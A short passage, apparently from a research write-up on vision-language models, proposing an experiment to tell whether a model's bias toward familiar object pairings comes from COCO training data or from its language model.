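A similar test could show whether the preference for familiar combinations comes from COCO. Researchers could choose pairs of objects that often appear together in COCO but rarely in another collection, then measure the output layer's scores on pictures from that collection that show only one of the two objects. High scores for the missing object would suggest that the model learned the association outside that collection. COCO would be a likely source, but the language model could also have learned the association from text, so researchers would need to compare the model with one that has the same language model but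 no COCO training.
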